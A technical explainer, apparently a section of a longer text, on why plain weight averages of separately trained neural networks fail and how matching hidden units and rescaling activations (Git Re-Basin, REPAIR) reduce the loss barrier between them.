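The permutation symmetry of a deep network's hidden units is enough to prove that its loss can't be convex over its whole weight space. Swapping two hidden units in a trained network gives a copy that computes the same function, so if the loss were convex, the average of the two networks would perform at least as well. But the two units are identical in that average, so the network has effectively lost one of them. Averaging over every possible reordering makes all the units in each hidden layer identical, so the result can represent no more than a network with one unit per hidden layer. Convexity would require this network to perform as well as the original, which it generally can't.

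The quadratic example also assumes that all members scatter around one minimum, which separate starts generally don't do. Standard random initialisation treats all the hidden units in a fully connected layer alike, so the *expected* trained weights are the same for every unit. As more starts are averaged, their individual errors cancel, but the average approaches a network of identical units. The shared error is then very large, and adding more starts doesn't remove it.

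Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues averaged the weights of eight separately trained networks that label regions of satellite images. The individual networks had a mean F1 score of 76.2, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. The averaged network scored only 7.2 and got zero on every class except roads.

The Taylor expansion fails for a related reason. It is accurate only when the members are so close that a few terms describe the network at all weights between theirs, and independent training does not keep them that close. An ensemble of the same networks avoids this problem because it never evaluates the network at weights between theirs.

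### When in training averaging starts to work

If averaging works because gradients are constant, it should become possible once the gradients settle during training. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) tested this idea in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. They describe a trained network as its starting function plus the sum of the small changes made at each training step, each approximated linearly. This "telescoping" sum follows a real network much more closely than a single linear approximation for the whole of training.

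Consider two copies of a network that train identically up to step $t'$ and then receive their data in different orders. If the gradients of the output with respect to the weights no longer change after $t'$, each copy ends with

$$f(\theta_i)\approx f(\theta_{t'})+\nabla f(\theta_{t'})^\top(\theta_i-\theta_{t'}) .$$

The output is now linear in the weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the predictions. If the ensemble does no worse than its members, the weight average does no worse either, and the barrier is zero.

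Jeffares and colleagues looked for this transition in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much the gradients changed over the epoch after each possible branching point. Averaging stopped reducing accuracy at about the time the gradients became more stable, and the match was clearest in the output layer. A version pretrained on photographs of house numbers had a much lower barrier, and its gradients in the hidden and output layers stabilized earlier.

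The match was only partial, because some gradients kept changing after averaging had begun to work. The network was therefore not truly linear at that point. The pretrained network averaged better than the randomly initialised one, yet its gradients for batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations during training) changed more. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that stable gradients can't fully explain why averaging works. That seems right, since the derivation shows only that constant gradients are sufficient, not that they are necessary.

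The explanation also depends on the shared training before step $t'$. Networks with separate random initialisations have no common point from which to measure their later changes. Even if each network's gradients stayed constant during training, they would differ between the two networks because the initial weights differ, so averaging would mix coefficients that multiply different features.

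## Why plain averages of separately started networks usually fail

Averaging $N$ sets of normally distributed random weights before any training only shrinks their scale, by a factor of $\sqrt N$. Multiplying the averaged weights by $\sqrt N$ gives an ordinary random initialisation, no better or worse than any other. Many programs use a uniform distribution instead. The distribution of the average is then more bell-shaped than that of a single draw, but its standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

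If the scale is left uncorrected, the signal in a deep network shrinks at every layer. A ReLU unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so halving its input halves its output. Suppose we average $N=4$ random initialisations of a network with ten ReLU layers and no biases (constants added to a unit's input). The averaged weights are typically half their proper size, so each layer halves the signal again and the outputs are about $(1/2)^{10}=1/1024$ as large as they should be. Training also slows down, because the gradient for one layer's weights contains the product of the other nine layers' weights and so starts at roughly $1/512$ of its proper size.

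Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Variance Problem in Fully Decentralized Neural-Network Systems*, observed this failure in gossip learning, where machines train their own copies of a network and average weights with their neighbours, without a central server. They simulated 50 machines that started from different random weights, trained a small network on handwritten digits, and averaged with eight neighbours after every training step. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time before it rose. On the machine they examined, the variance of the layers' weights fell nearly 50-fold within the first ten rounds. This is roughly the expected drop, because repeated averaging pulls all the machines toward the mean of their 50 initialisations, which has a fiftieth of the variance of a single one.

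To check that averaging caused the delay, they took a network layout in which the delay had largely disappeared and started every machine with the average of all the untrained networks. The delay came back, even though no training had preceded the averaging. Rescaling each layer after every average, so that the variance of its weights matched the mean variance for that layer across the networks being averaged, removed the delay. The machines then reached 90% accuracy nearly ten times sooner.

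Rescaling works here because untrained networks contain nothing learned that averaging could destroy. (Averages of untrained fully connected networks can even classify above chance after a suitable reordering of their units, as Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, discovered.)

### Two perfect networks with a useless average

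The simplest failure after training needs only one input, two ReLU hidden units and no biases. Give the hidden units the weights 1 and −1, and give both output weights the value 1. The network then computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x| .$$

Swapping the two hidden units changes their weights to −1 and 1. The output weights stay the same, and the network still computes $|x|$. If the task is to output $|x|$, the original and swapped networks are both perfect. Averaging their weights makes both hidden weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

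The failure begins well before the midpoint. With share $\lambda$ of one network and $1-\lambda$ of the other, the output is $|2\lambda-1|\,|x|$, so moving a quarter of the way from either network to the other halves it. At the midpoint the output is zero for every input, so the barrier for squared error is the mean of $x^2$. Rescaling can't help there, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Units in the same order can still differ in scale. A network with hidden weights 10 and −10 and output weights of 0.1 also computes $|x|$. Averaging it with the original network gives hidden weights of ±5.5 and output weights of 0.55, so the averaged network computes about $3|x|$. Scale differences are probably a smaller problem in practice. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) found that the variance of each layer's weights was nearly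 the same across separate runs with the same training settings, although this is weak evidence about individual units.

### How many orders there are

Every hidden layer allows the same kind of swap. Let $W_\ell$ be a layer's weight matrix, $z$ its input, $\phi$ the function that each unit applies, and $P$ a matrix that reorders the units. Since $\phi$ acts on each unit separately,

$$W_{\ell+1}P^\top\phi(PW_\ell z)=W_{\ell+1}\phi(W_\ell z),$$

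and the reordered network computes exactly what the original did.

The $d$ units in a layer can be ordered in $d!$ ways. The number of possible orderings for a whole network is the product of these counts over its hidden layers (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). A layer of 512 units, a common width in image classifiers, has $512!$ orderings, or about $3.5\times10^{1166}$. Three such layers together have around $10^{3500}$.

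Ordinary training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of these orders. On average, a random reordering leaves exactly one unit in place, however wide the layer is. So even if two separate starts had learned the same 512 features, a plain average would typically pair about one of them correctly and blend the other 511 with unrelated features.

Researchers in neuroevolution, who improve networks through mutation and selection, knew about this problem by the early 1990s. They wanted to use crossover, which builds a child network from parts of two parents. Suppose one parent has learned features in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. A child that takes its first two units from the first parent and its third from the second has features A, B and A, but not C. They called the problem "competing conventions", because the parents follow different conventions about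 which unit does which job. Averaging does more damage than crossover, because the child at least inherits whole features, whereas the average of these two parents contains B and two copies of a blend of A and C.

The first proposals to average trained weights date from the same decade. Joachim Utans's *Weight averaging for neural networks and local resampling schemes* (1996) suggested replacing an ensemble with a single network that has the averaged weights. Utans tied the idea to local resampling, which starts networks from a common solution and retrains them on resampled data. The units then tend to stay in the same order, so the proposal avoided the hard case of averaging separately started networks.

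### Accuracy at the level of an untrained network

In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021), Wortsman, Horton and colleagues treat it as established that averaging the weights of two trained image classifiers gives a network no more accurate than an untrained one, whether or not the two runs began from the same weights.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested an easier case than separate starts, in which two copies of a network had the same initial weights and differed only in the data order and the random distortions of the training images. The error along the straight line between the two copies' weights still rose to the level of random guessing for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. The only exception was LeNet on handwritten digits, where the error rose by less than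 a percentage point. Because the LeNet copies shared their initial weights, this result isn't evidence that separately started small networks average well, though people sometimes cite it that way.

Direct measurements on separately started networks support the same conclusion. *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2019) averaged groups of four and six VGG11 networks, each trained from its own initialisation. *Non-Uniform Parameter-Wise Model Merging* (2024) used plain averages as a baseline for newer methods.

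| Source | Networks | Test data | Members' mean accuracy | Plain average | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* | 4 VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 10.00% | 10% |
| *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* | 6 VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 10.00% | 10% |
| *Non-Uniform Parameter-Wise Model Merging* | VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 10.5% | 10% |
| *Non-Uniform Parameter-Wise Model Merging* | ResNet20 | CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 1.6% | 1% |

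Crisostomi averaged five networks from different initialisations and got 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The results were the same for both architectures or widths tested on each dataset. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports that even a more elaborate method of combining ResNet50 networks reached only 1.38% on ImageNet, barely more than plain averaging.

In these results, the plain average does worse than every baseline in the comparison, including a single start that used a fraction of the compute. The main known exception is extremely wide networks, for which plain averages of separate starts can begin to work. Separately trained transformers also have loss barriers between them.

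### Variance collapse

Blending unrelated features should lower accuracy, but it isn't obvious why accuracy should fall to chance. Large networks rarely cancel as completely as the two that compute $|x|$, but in *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced much of the loss to a partial cancellation that they call variance collapse.

A unit in the first hidden layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the network's inputs. All members receive the same inputs, so the averaged unit's sum is the mean of the members' sums. Suppose each of these $N$ sums has variance $v$ across the data, and any two of them have correlation $c$. The variance of their mean is

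$$v\,\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}.$$

Averaging preserves all of the variance if the units respond identically ($c=1$), but only $1/N$ of it if they are unrelated ($c$ is about zero), as with random weights.

This is the same factor that reduced the members' individual errors in the quadratic example. Averaging shrinks whatever differs between the members, whether error or useful signal. The differences are mostly error when all the members lie near one minimum, but they include most of what the networks have learned when units in the same position do different jobs in different members.

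The loss compounds with depth. If every layer lost the same share of its variance, the figures would be:

| Members | Correlation | Variance left after one layer | After ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 52% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 0.00001% |

The formula is exact only for the first layer. Deeper layers of the averaged network receive inputs that averaging has already mixed and weakened, so the last column is a rough guide. It still shows why adding more networks makes a plain average worse.

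Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of 0.4 between corresponding units after matching, so averaging even a matched pair of networks loses 30% of the variance in the first layer. Networks from separate starts therefore aren't simply reordered copies of each other. In two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, some matched first-layer filters looked nearly identical, while others had no close counterpart.

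Their measurements in deeper layers fit the calculation. In a 35-layer fully connected network interpolated from a matched pair, almost no variance was left by the last layer, and unmatched pairs did worse. For matched VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, the variance fell more than tenfold by the final layers. If the last layers hardly respond to the input, the network gives nearly the same answer for every input.

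The scores of plain averages are consistent with this. CIFAR-10 has exactly 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so a classifier that always gives the same label scores exactly 10.00%, as the averages of both groups of VGG11 networks did. A classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10\approx2.30$, and Crisostomi's average of five VGG16 networks had a loss of 2.31. The average of five ResNet20 networks had a higher loss, 3.07, which means that it was often confident and wrong.

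Batch normalisation does not prevent the collapse because, after training, it rescales activations by fixed factors calculated from the training activations, and these factors do not adjust when the signal weakens. Layer normalisation recalculates the scale for every input. With matched pairs of wide ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, Jordan and colleagues measured a midpoint accuracy of 32.3% with batch normalisation and 90.3% with layer normalisation. So once the units correspond, shrinkage seems to cause most of the remaining damage.

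Averaging unmatched networks blends their features as well as shrinking the signal. Rescaling strengthens the signal but can't separate the blended features. When Jordan and colleagues restored the variance without first matching the units, accuracy improved near the two original networks but not near the midpoint.

### Nearly perpendicular weights

Averaging also shrinks the weights. Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between two VGG16 networks trained from different seeds. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it was between −0.01 and 0.07 in every layer. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 71% as long as either one, and the mean of four is half as long. A plain average of trained networks therefore shrinks the weights almost as much as an average of random ones.

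This probably helps explain why further training didn't make the averages accurate in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*. Despite many attempts with different learning rates and schedules, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the four-network average only to 12.40% and that of the six-network average only to 11.01%. Halving the weights in every layer of a VGG11, which originally has no normalisation layers, would weaken its gradients much as in the untrained example.

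Networks that are far apart can still average well, though. Wortsman and colleagues also trained lines of networks, starting from two random initialisations and adjusting both ends together so that the networks between them performed well. On CIFAR-10, the ends stayed nearly perpendicular and about as far apart as random weights, yet the midpoint performed as well as or better than a normally trained network. Averages of independently trained networks usually fail because nothing in the training makes the networks between them perform well.

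### Curved paths between separate solutions

Two solutions with a high barrier on the straight line between them can still be connected by a curved path along which the loss stays low. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler reported such paths between trained image classifiers. Garipov's group trained a curve between the two networks, while Draxler's started with a straight line and gradually bent it away from regions of high loss.

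Adding a spare hidden unit to the $|x|$ network shows how such a path can exist. At first the spare unit has an output weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. The two original units can then trade places without any change in what the network computes:

1. Set the spare unit's hidden weight to 1. It now computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, like the first unit, but still has no effect on the output.
2. Gradually move the first unit's output weight to the spare unit. The total stays the same.
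3. Change the first unit's hidden weight from 1 to −1, which is harmless because its output weight is now zero.
4. Move the second unit's output weight to the first unit, since both now compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.
5. Change the second unit's hidden weight to 1, and move the spare unit's output weight to it.

The network computes $|x|$ at every point on this path. Without the spare unit, no such path exists, because each hidden weight would have to pass through zero to change sign, and the other unit can't then produce $|x|$ alone.

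The midpoint of the straight line between the same two networks still outputs zero. Averaging the weights gives that midpoint, so a low-loss curve around it doesn't help. One could use a network from the middle of the curve instead, but finding it takes further training, and low loss along the curve doesn't make that network better than the ones at the ends.

The 2018 evidence for truly separate starts is also weaker than later papers often assumed. Tian and colleagues (2026) noticed that the training script Garipov's group released uses the same seed in every run unless the user changes it. Two VGG16 networks trained with the default seed had cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98 in their layers, so their weights were closely related. With different seeds, Garipov's method found a path on which the training loss peaked above 1.15. Draxler's method gave peaks from 0.52 to 1.65 in four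 attempts with ResNet20, where a well-trained network has a loss of about 0.01 and an untrained one about 2.3. Garipov's published networks may still have had different initial weights, since the group could have set other seeds by hand.

Tian and colleagues (2026) then built a more reliable method. It moves some layers of one network a small step toward those of the other, rescales them to their original variance, trains briefly until the loss is low again, and repeats. The rescaling is the same correction that removed the delay in gossip learning. The method connected separately started networks in newer architectures, including MobileNet, EfficientNet and a compact vision transformer. They tested at least ten pairs of networks for each of ResNet18, the transformer and one other design, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout.

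Finding these paths takes far more computation than training the networks they connect. Training each ResNet18 took 30 passes through the data, while finding a path between two of them took the equivalent of at least 3,584. The test loss also rose along the path, even though the training loss stayed low.

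## Matching hidden units before averaging

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, so one can reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging the two. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that for wide networks this is enough to remove the loss barrier between them. On their view, the separate low-loss regions where training runs end are mostly reordered copies of a single region, and a suitable reordering moves nearly any solution into it.

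The conjecture applies only above some unspecified minimum width and to solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method) is likely to reach. Even if true, it implies only that a matched average performs no worse than its members do on average.

A counterexample in *Git Re-Basin* shows that the restriction to solutions that SGD reaches is necessary. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, must recognise points whose first coordinate is negative and whose second is positive. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer. The other checks them in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but all four possible reorderings of the units leave a barrier. Reordering only moves units within a layer, so it can't help when two networks do the same work in different layers.

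Entezari and colleagues couldn't try every order of the hidden units in larger networks, so they tested the conjecture indirectly with more than 3,000 trained networks. They compared barriers between independent starts with barriers between randomly shuffled copies of one trained network. Undoing the shuffle is sure to remove the barrier between copies. The two kinds of barrier changed in nearly the same way with width and depth, which they took as evidence that separate starts differ mainly by a shuffle.

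*Git Re-Basin* objects that the barriers could look the same even if separate starts had found truly different solutions. This seems right, since a plain average can fail just as badly whether the solutions are truly different or only have their hidden units in a different order.

Entezari and colleagues also searched for good orders with simulated annealing, which tries random reorderings and tends to keep those that improve the average. It removed the barrier between some pairs of small networks trained on handwritten digits, but not between VGG or ResNet networks. It also couldn't unscramble shuffled copies of those larger networks, for which a good order is known to exist, so its failure there is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

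### Matching by activations

A much faster approach pairs units that respond alike. Yixuan Li and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and it works as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations of every hidden unit.
2. For each layer, fill in a similarity matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how alike unit $i$ of network A and unit $j$ of network B respond. Correlation is a common choice.
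3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. Reorder B's units to fit, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights along with it.

One can also derive the method as a least-squares problem. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ hold a layer's activations, with one row per unit and one column per input, and let the matrix $P$ reorder B's units. Then

$$\|Z_A-PZ_B\|^2=\|Z_A\|^2+\|Z_B\|^2-2\,\langle P,\;Z_AZ_B^\top\rangle ,$$

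where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Only the last term depends on $P$. The order that brings the activations closest together is therefore the one with the largest total in the similarity matrix $Z_AZ_B^\top$.

Step 3 is known as the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly without trying every order. Suppose a layer has three units, with these correlations:

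| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Taking the best remaining pair each time gives A1–B1, A3–B3 and A2–B2, for a total of 1.8. The Hungarian algorithm does better. It first turns similarities into costs, here by subtracting each entry from 0.9. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that row, and the smallest remaining cost in each column from that column:

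| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every pairing uses each row and column exactly once, so these subtractions lower every pairing's total by the same amount and don't change which pairing has the lowest total. A pairing made up entirely of zeros must be optimal. Here that pairing is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, whose correlations sum to 2.2. (If the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm adjusts the entries further until they do.) Swapping B1 and B2 before averaging slightly lowers A1's correlation with its partner but raises A2's from 0.3 to 0.8.

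The layers don't affect one another's pairings, so one pass over some data is enough. Benzing and colleagues usually used 10,000 images and found that fewer images gave equally good pairings.

### Matching by weights

*Git Re-Basin* also introduced a method that needs no data. It looks for the reordering of network B that brings its weights closest to A's. By the same algebra as before, this means maximising the sum over layers of

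$$\langle W_\ell^A,\;P_\ell W_\ell^B P_{\ell-1}^\top\rangle ,$$

where $W_\ell$ is a layer's weight matrix and $P_\ell$ reorders its units. Each weight matrix now depends on two orders, because reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs to the next. With two or more hidden layers the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

The method therefore improves one layer at a time. If the orders of the neighbouring layers stay fixed, the best order for layer $\ell$ is an ordinary assignment problem with the similarity matrix

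$$W_\ell^A P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^B)^\top+(W_{\ell+1}^A)^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B .$$

The first term compares the units' incoming weights, and the second compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm visits the hidden layers in random order, solves this problem for each, and repeats until nothing changes. It must stop because every change raises the total and there are finitely many ways to order the units, but it may not find the best solution.

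*Git Re-Basin* reports that this took 3 seconds for a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and 33 seconds for a ResNet50. For two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, the matched average reached 51.0% accuracy when the algorithm made repeated passes until it settled, but only 7% after a single pass.

Matching by weights is less dependable when training is incomplete. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, found that it failed to match two VGG-16 networks before about epoch 80 of 150. The order of hidden units found at the end of training also worked for the earlier checkpoints, so good orders existed that the method had missed. The method relies on large weights, which develop late. Matching by activations was generally more robust.

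A third method in *Git Re-Basin*, the straight-through estimator, searches for the order of hidden units that minimises the loss of the averaged network. It gives the best results for pairs of networks but requires far more computation.

The architecture limits all of these methods. In a ResNet, shortcut connections add the outputs of several layers together, so those layers must all order their units the same way. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, allows so few reorderings that matching fails. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) uses reordering for a different purpose and studies merged networks in which the two original computations run almost independently.

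### Restoring the signal after matching

Matched units typically have a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging still causes variance collapse. REPAIR, the method that Jordan and colleagues proposed, rescales each hidden unit of the averaged network so that the mean and standard deviation of its input signal equal the averages of the members' values. For a first-layer unit at the midpoint, the scaling factor is

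$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}} ,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the members' standard deviations and $c$ is the correlation. With equal standard deviations and $c=0.4$, the factor is about 1.2.

The formula is only approximate for deeper layers, but it works well in simple networks. On handwritten digits, it let averages of fully connected networks with up to 27 layers exceed 90% accuracy, compared with six layers without it. It wasn't enough for ResNet50 on ImageNet, so Jordan and colleagues also developed an exact version:

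1. Insert a batch-normalisation layer after each group of units to correct.
2. Set its output mean and standard deviation to the averages of the members' values.
3. Run about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network, so that the new layers can measure the signal they actually receive.
4. Freeze the new layers and fold their scaling into the existing weights.

The corrected average has the same architecture as each member and takes the same compute to run. If a network already has batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, correcting those layers amounts to resetting BatchNorm (recomputing its stored means and variances from training data). Doing the same to a member would change almost nothing, since its statistics are already right, so the correction doesn't give the average an unfair advantage.

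### How much of the barrier remains

Jordan and colleagues measured these accuracies for pairs of networks with activation matching:

| Networks | Data | Treatment | Members | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Matching | 95.5% | 66.0% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Matching and REPAIR | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Matching | about 77% | below 1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Matching and REPAIR | about 77% | 56.5% |
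| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | Matching and REPAIR | about 77% | 64.2% |

These results are much better than plain averaging, but every average in the table is still worse than the networks it combines. The same is true of VGG11 on CIFAR-10. When two networks from *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* were matched by their weights and averaged, the result scored 86.6%, while the individual networks typically score about 90%.

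*Git Re-Basin* removed the barrier for fully connected networks on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width still had a clear barrier after matching. The barrier shrank as the networks grew wider and reached zero at 32 times the ordinary width. Those networks had about a thousand times as many weights as an ordinary ResNet-20, because the number of weights grows with roughly the square of the width.

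They also used layer normalisation instead of the usual batch normalisation. Jordan and colleagues argue that this difference explains why earlier attempts with standard ResNets failed, because layer normalisation prevents much of the variance collapse. With REPAIR, ResNet-20 networks 16 times the ordinary width had a loss barrier below 0.05 with either kind of normalisation.

Harder tasks seem to require wider networks. The widest of those ResNet-20 networks had 1,024 channels in their last block and almost no barrier on CIFAR-10. By Jordan and colleagues' measure, the last block of a standard ResNet50 is just as wide, but on ImageNet the average of several ResNet50 networks scored 20 points below the individual networks.

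More recent measurements also found a barrier between ordinary networks after matching. Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, matched pairs by weights and measured the barrier in the training loss. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.38 for ResNet-18, 0.52 for VGG11, 1.28 for VGG19 and 4.63 for DenseNet, another deep convolutional design. ResNet-18 had a barrier of 2.91 on CIFAR-100 and 5.95 on ImageNet. Adding the members' own loss of 0.71 to the ImageNet barrier gives about 6.7, close to the 6.9 of a classifier that assigns equal probability to all 1,000 classes. Greater width again lowered the barrier, to about 0.012 for 22-layer residual networks eight times the ordinary width.

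*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) likewise reports that earlier work found matching works better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones. It extends weight matching to networks that route each input through a few of many subnetworks. Transformers also have symmetries beyond reordering.

### Low barriers between distant networks

Matching brings the weights of two networks only slightly closer together, so reduced distance probably isn't the main reason it works. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) found in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* that it shortened the distance between two VGG11 or ResNet20 networks by only about 7%, and between small fully connected networks by 18% to 20%.

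The networks also remained too far apart for a local approximation. A second-order Taylor expansion around the two networks predicted a barrier of 2.96 for VGG11 and 7.52 for ResNet20, but the measured values at the midpoint were 0.04 and 0.17. The quadratic approximation that explains averages of nearby checkpoints therefore can't explain these results.

Ito and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the directions in which each layer amplifies its input. Any weight matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, by amounts called singular values. The singular values were almost identical across ten separate starts, while the directions were unrelated until the units were matched. Matching mainly aligned the directions that had the largest singular values. In wide networks, the inputs to hidden layers also lay mostly along those directions.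 The averaged layer can therefore transform typical inputs much as the original layers do, even though most of their weights still differ.

This also suggests why width helps, since Ito and colleagues saw the inputs concentrate in this way only when the network was wide enough. However, they analyze one layer at a time and acknowledge that this doesn't explain how the effects combine in a deep network.

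### Untrained networks and high learning rates

Benzing and colleagues asked when during training networks from separate starts become compatible. They trained pairs of fully connected networks for five epochs, matched their hidden units by activations, and found that the barrier disappeared if the networks were wide enough. They then applied the same reordering to the two networks' untrained weights and averaged them. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, the average of two untrained networks classified well above chance. With one hidden layer, accuracy kept rising as they matched and averaged more untrained networks.

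Averaging random weights produces a working classifier because the reordering itself contains information from training. Specifying one order for 512 units takes about 3,900 bits, which is enough to encode something about the data. Once the units correspond, averaging more networks cancels their unrelated random parts and leaves what the chosen orders have in common. These averages do better than chance but worse than a trained network.

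Benzing and colleagues also found such orders without training the networks, by calculating from the data how each network's weights would change in its first update.

Matched averages of untrained convolutional networks, however, stayed at about chance, and a noticeable barrier remained between trained ones in most settings, even at large widths. The barrier grew when Benzing and colleagues raised the learning rate. They saw this with several convolutional architectures, datasets and optimisers, but not with fully connected networks, and they interpret it as SGD reaching a more diverse set of solutions.

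Ito and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study by Xingyu Qu and Samuel Horvath in which higher learning rates and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made matching easier. Ito and colleagues found that these settings leave each layer with a smaller share of large singular values, so there are fewer important directions to align. The results may be compatible, because Benzing and colleagues saw the barrier rise at rates so high that some runs failed to converge. The barrier also depends on the optimiser. Sonthalia and colleagues measured a barrier of 1.37 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after training with Adam, compared with 0.38 after SGD.

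### What the proofs cover

Entezari and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer. If both networks have $h$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, then with high probability there is a reordering for which, on any given input of a fixed length, the interpolated network's output differs from the same mixture of the two outputs by at most about

$$h^{-1/(2d+4)} ,$$

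ignoring constants and logarithms. In a wide enough layer, nearly every random unit in one network has a close counterpart in the other. Close counterparts are much harder to find when each unit has many incoming weights, so the bound shrinks extremely slowly. With two inputs, halving it takes 256 times as many units. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, it takes about $10^{473}$ times as many. The theorem therefore shows what happens in the limit without explaining why matching works at widths people actually use.

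Damien Ferbach and colleagues extended the theory to trained networks in *Proving linear mode connectivity of neural networks via optimal transport* (2024). Optimal transport studies how to move one collection of points onto another with the least total movement. If each hidden unit is a point whose coordinates are its weights, the best one-to-one move between two layers is a reordering of the units. When the units of both networks behave like independent draws from the same distribution, the two collections become more alike as the layers widen, and matched units end up close together.

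According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), the established result covers wide networks with one hidden layer in the mean-field regime, an idealised limit in which each unit responds to the overall distribution of units and no individual unit matters much. Deep networks of ordinary width are outside this regime.

This mechanism also doesn't match the experiments. It depends on matched weights becoming close, but Ito and colleagues found low barriers between networks whose weights stayed far apart. A newer theorem in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) doesn't resolve the mismatch, because it doesn't identify reorderings or show that loss stays low along straight lines.

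### Three or more networks

Matching hidden units may work for pairs of networks but fail for larger groups. Sharma and colleagues call connectivity *weak* when each pair of networks may need its own reordering of hidden units, and *strong* when each network has a single order that works with all the others at once. Averaging three or more networks requires strong connectivity, but most of the published evidence is about weak connectivity.

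One experiment tested for strong connectivity by training three networks, A, B and C, matching A and B to C, and then measuring the barrier between A and B. The barrier was much higher than when A and B were matched directly, although it fell as the networks became wider.

The correlations between units may explain this. Suppose a unit in A and a unit in B each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same unit in C. If the rest of their behaviour is unrelated, their correlation with each other is only $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. Averaging the units from A and B keeps 58% of the variance, compared with 70% for a directly matched pair. Averaging all three keeps 55%.

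Matching every pair directly can also produce pairings that contradict one another. Unit 1 in A may correspond to unit 2 in B, which corresponds to unit 3 in C, which corresponds to unit 2 in A. A set of pairings is *cycle-consistent* if following any such loop leads back to the starting unit. In 2024, Donato Crisostomi and colleagues built a merging method around this requirement. With consistent pairings, the whole group can be averaged in one common order, but this doesn't ensure a low barrier. Matching A and B to C is automatically consistent, yet the barrier between A and B was still high.

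The matching method also makes a large difference. Ito and colleagues matched two networks to a third and averaged those two. Accuracy fell this far below the average of the two networks' own accuracies:

| Networks | Data | Weight matching | Straight-through estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 10.1 points | 32.0 points |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 7.2 points | 34.5 points |
| Fully connected | Fashion MNIST | 4.3 points | 16.0 points |
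| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |

The straight-through estimator finds orders of hidden units that work well only for the pair of networks it optimises. Weight matching aligns each network's main directions with those of the reference, so the other two networks also become partly aligned with each other.

Removing the symmetry before training can make matching unnecessary. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes networks in which some of each unit's weights stay fixed, so the units aren't interchangeable. Such networks, trained from separate starts, can have low loss barriers between them without any reordering.

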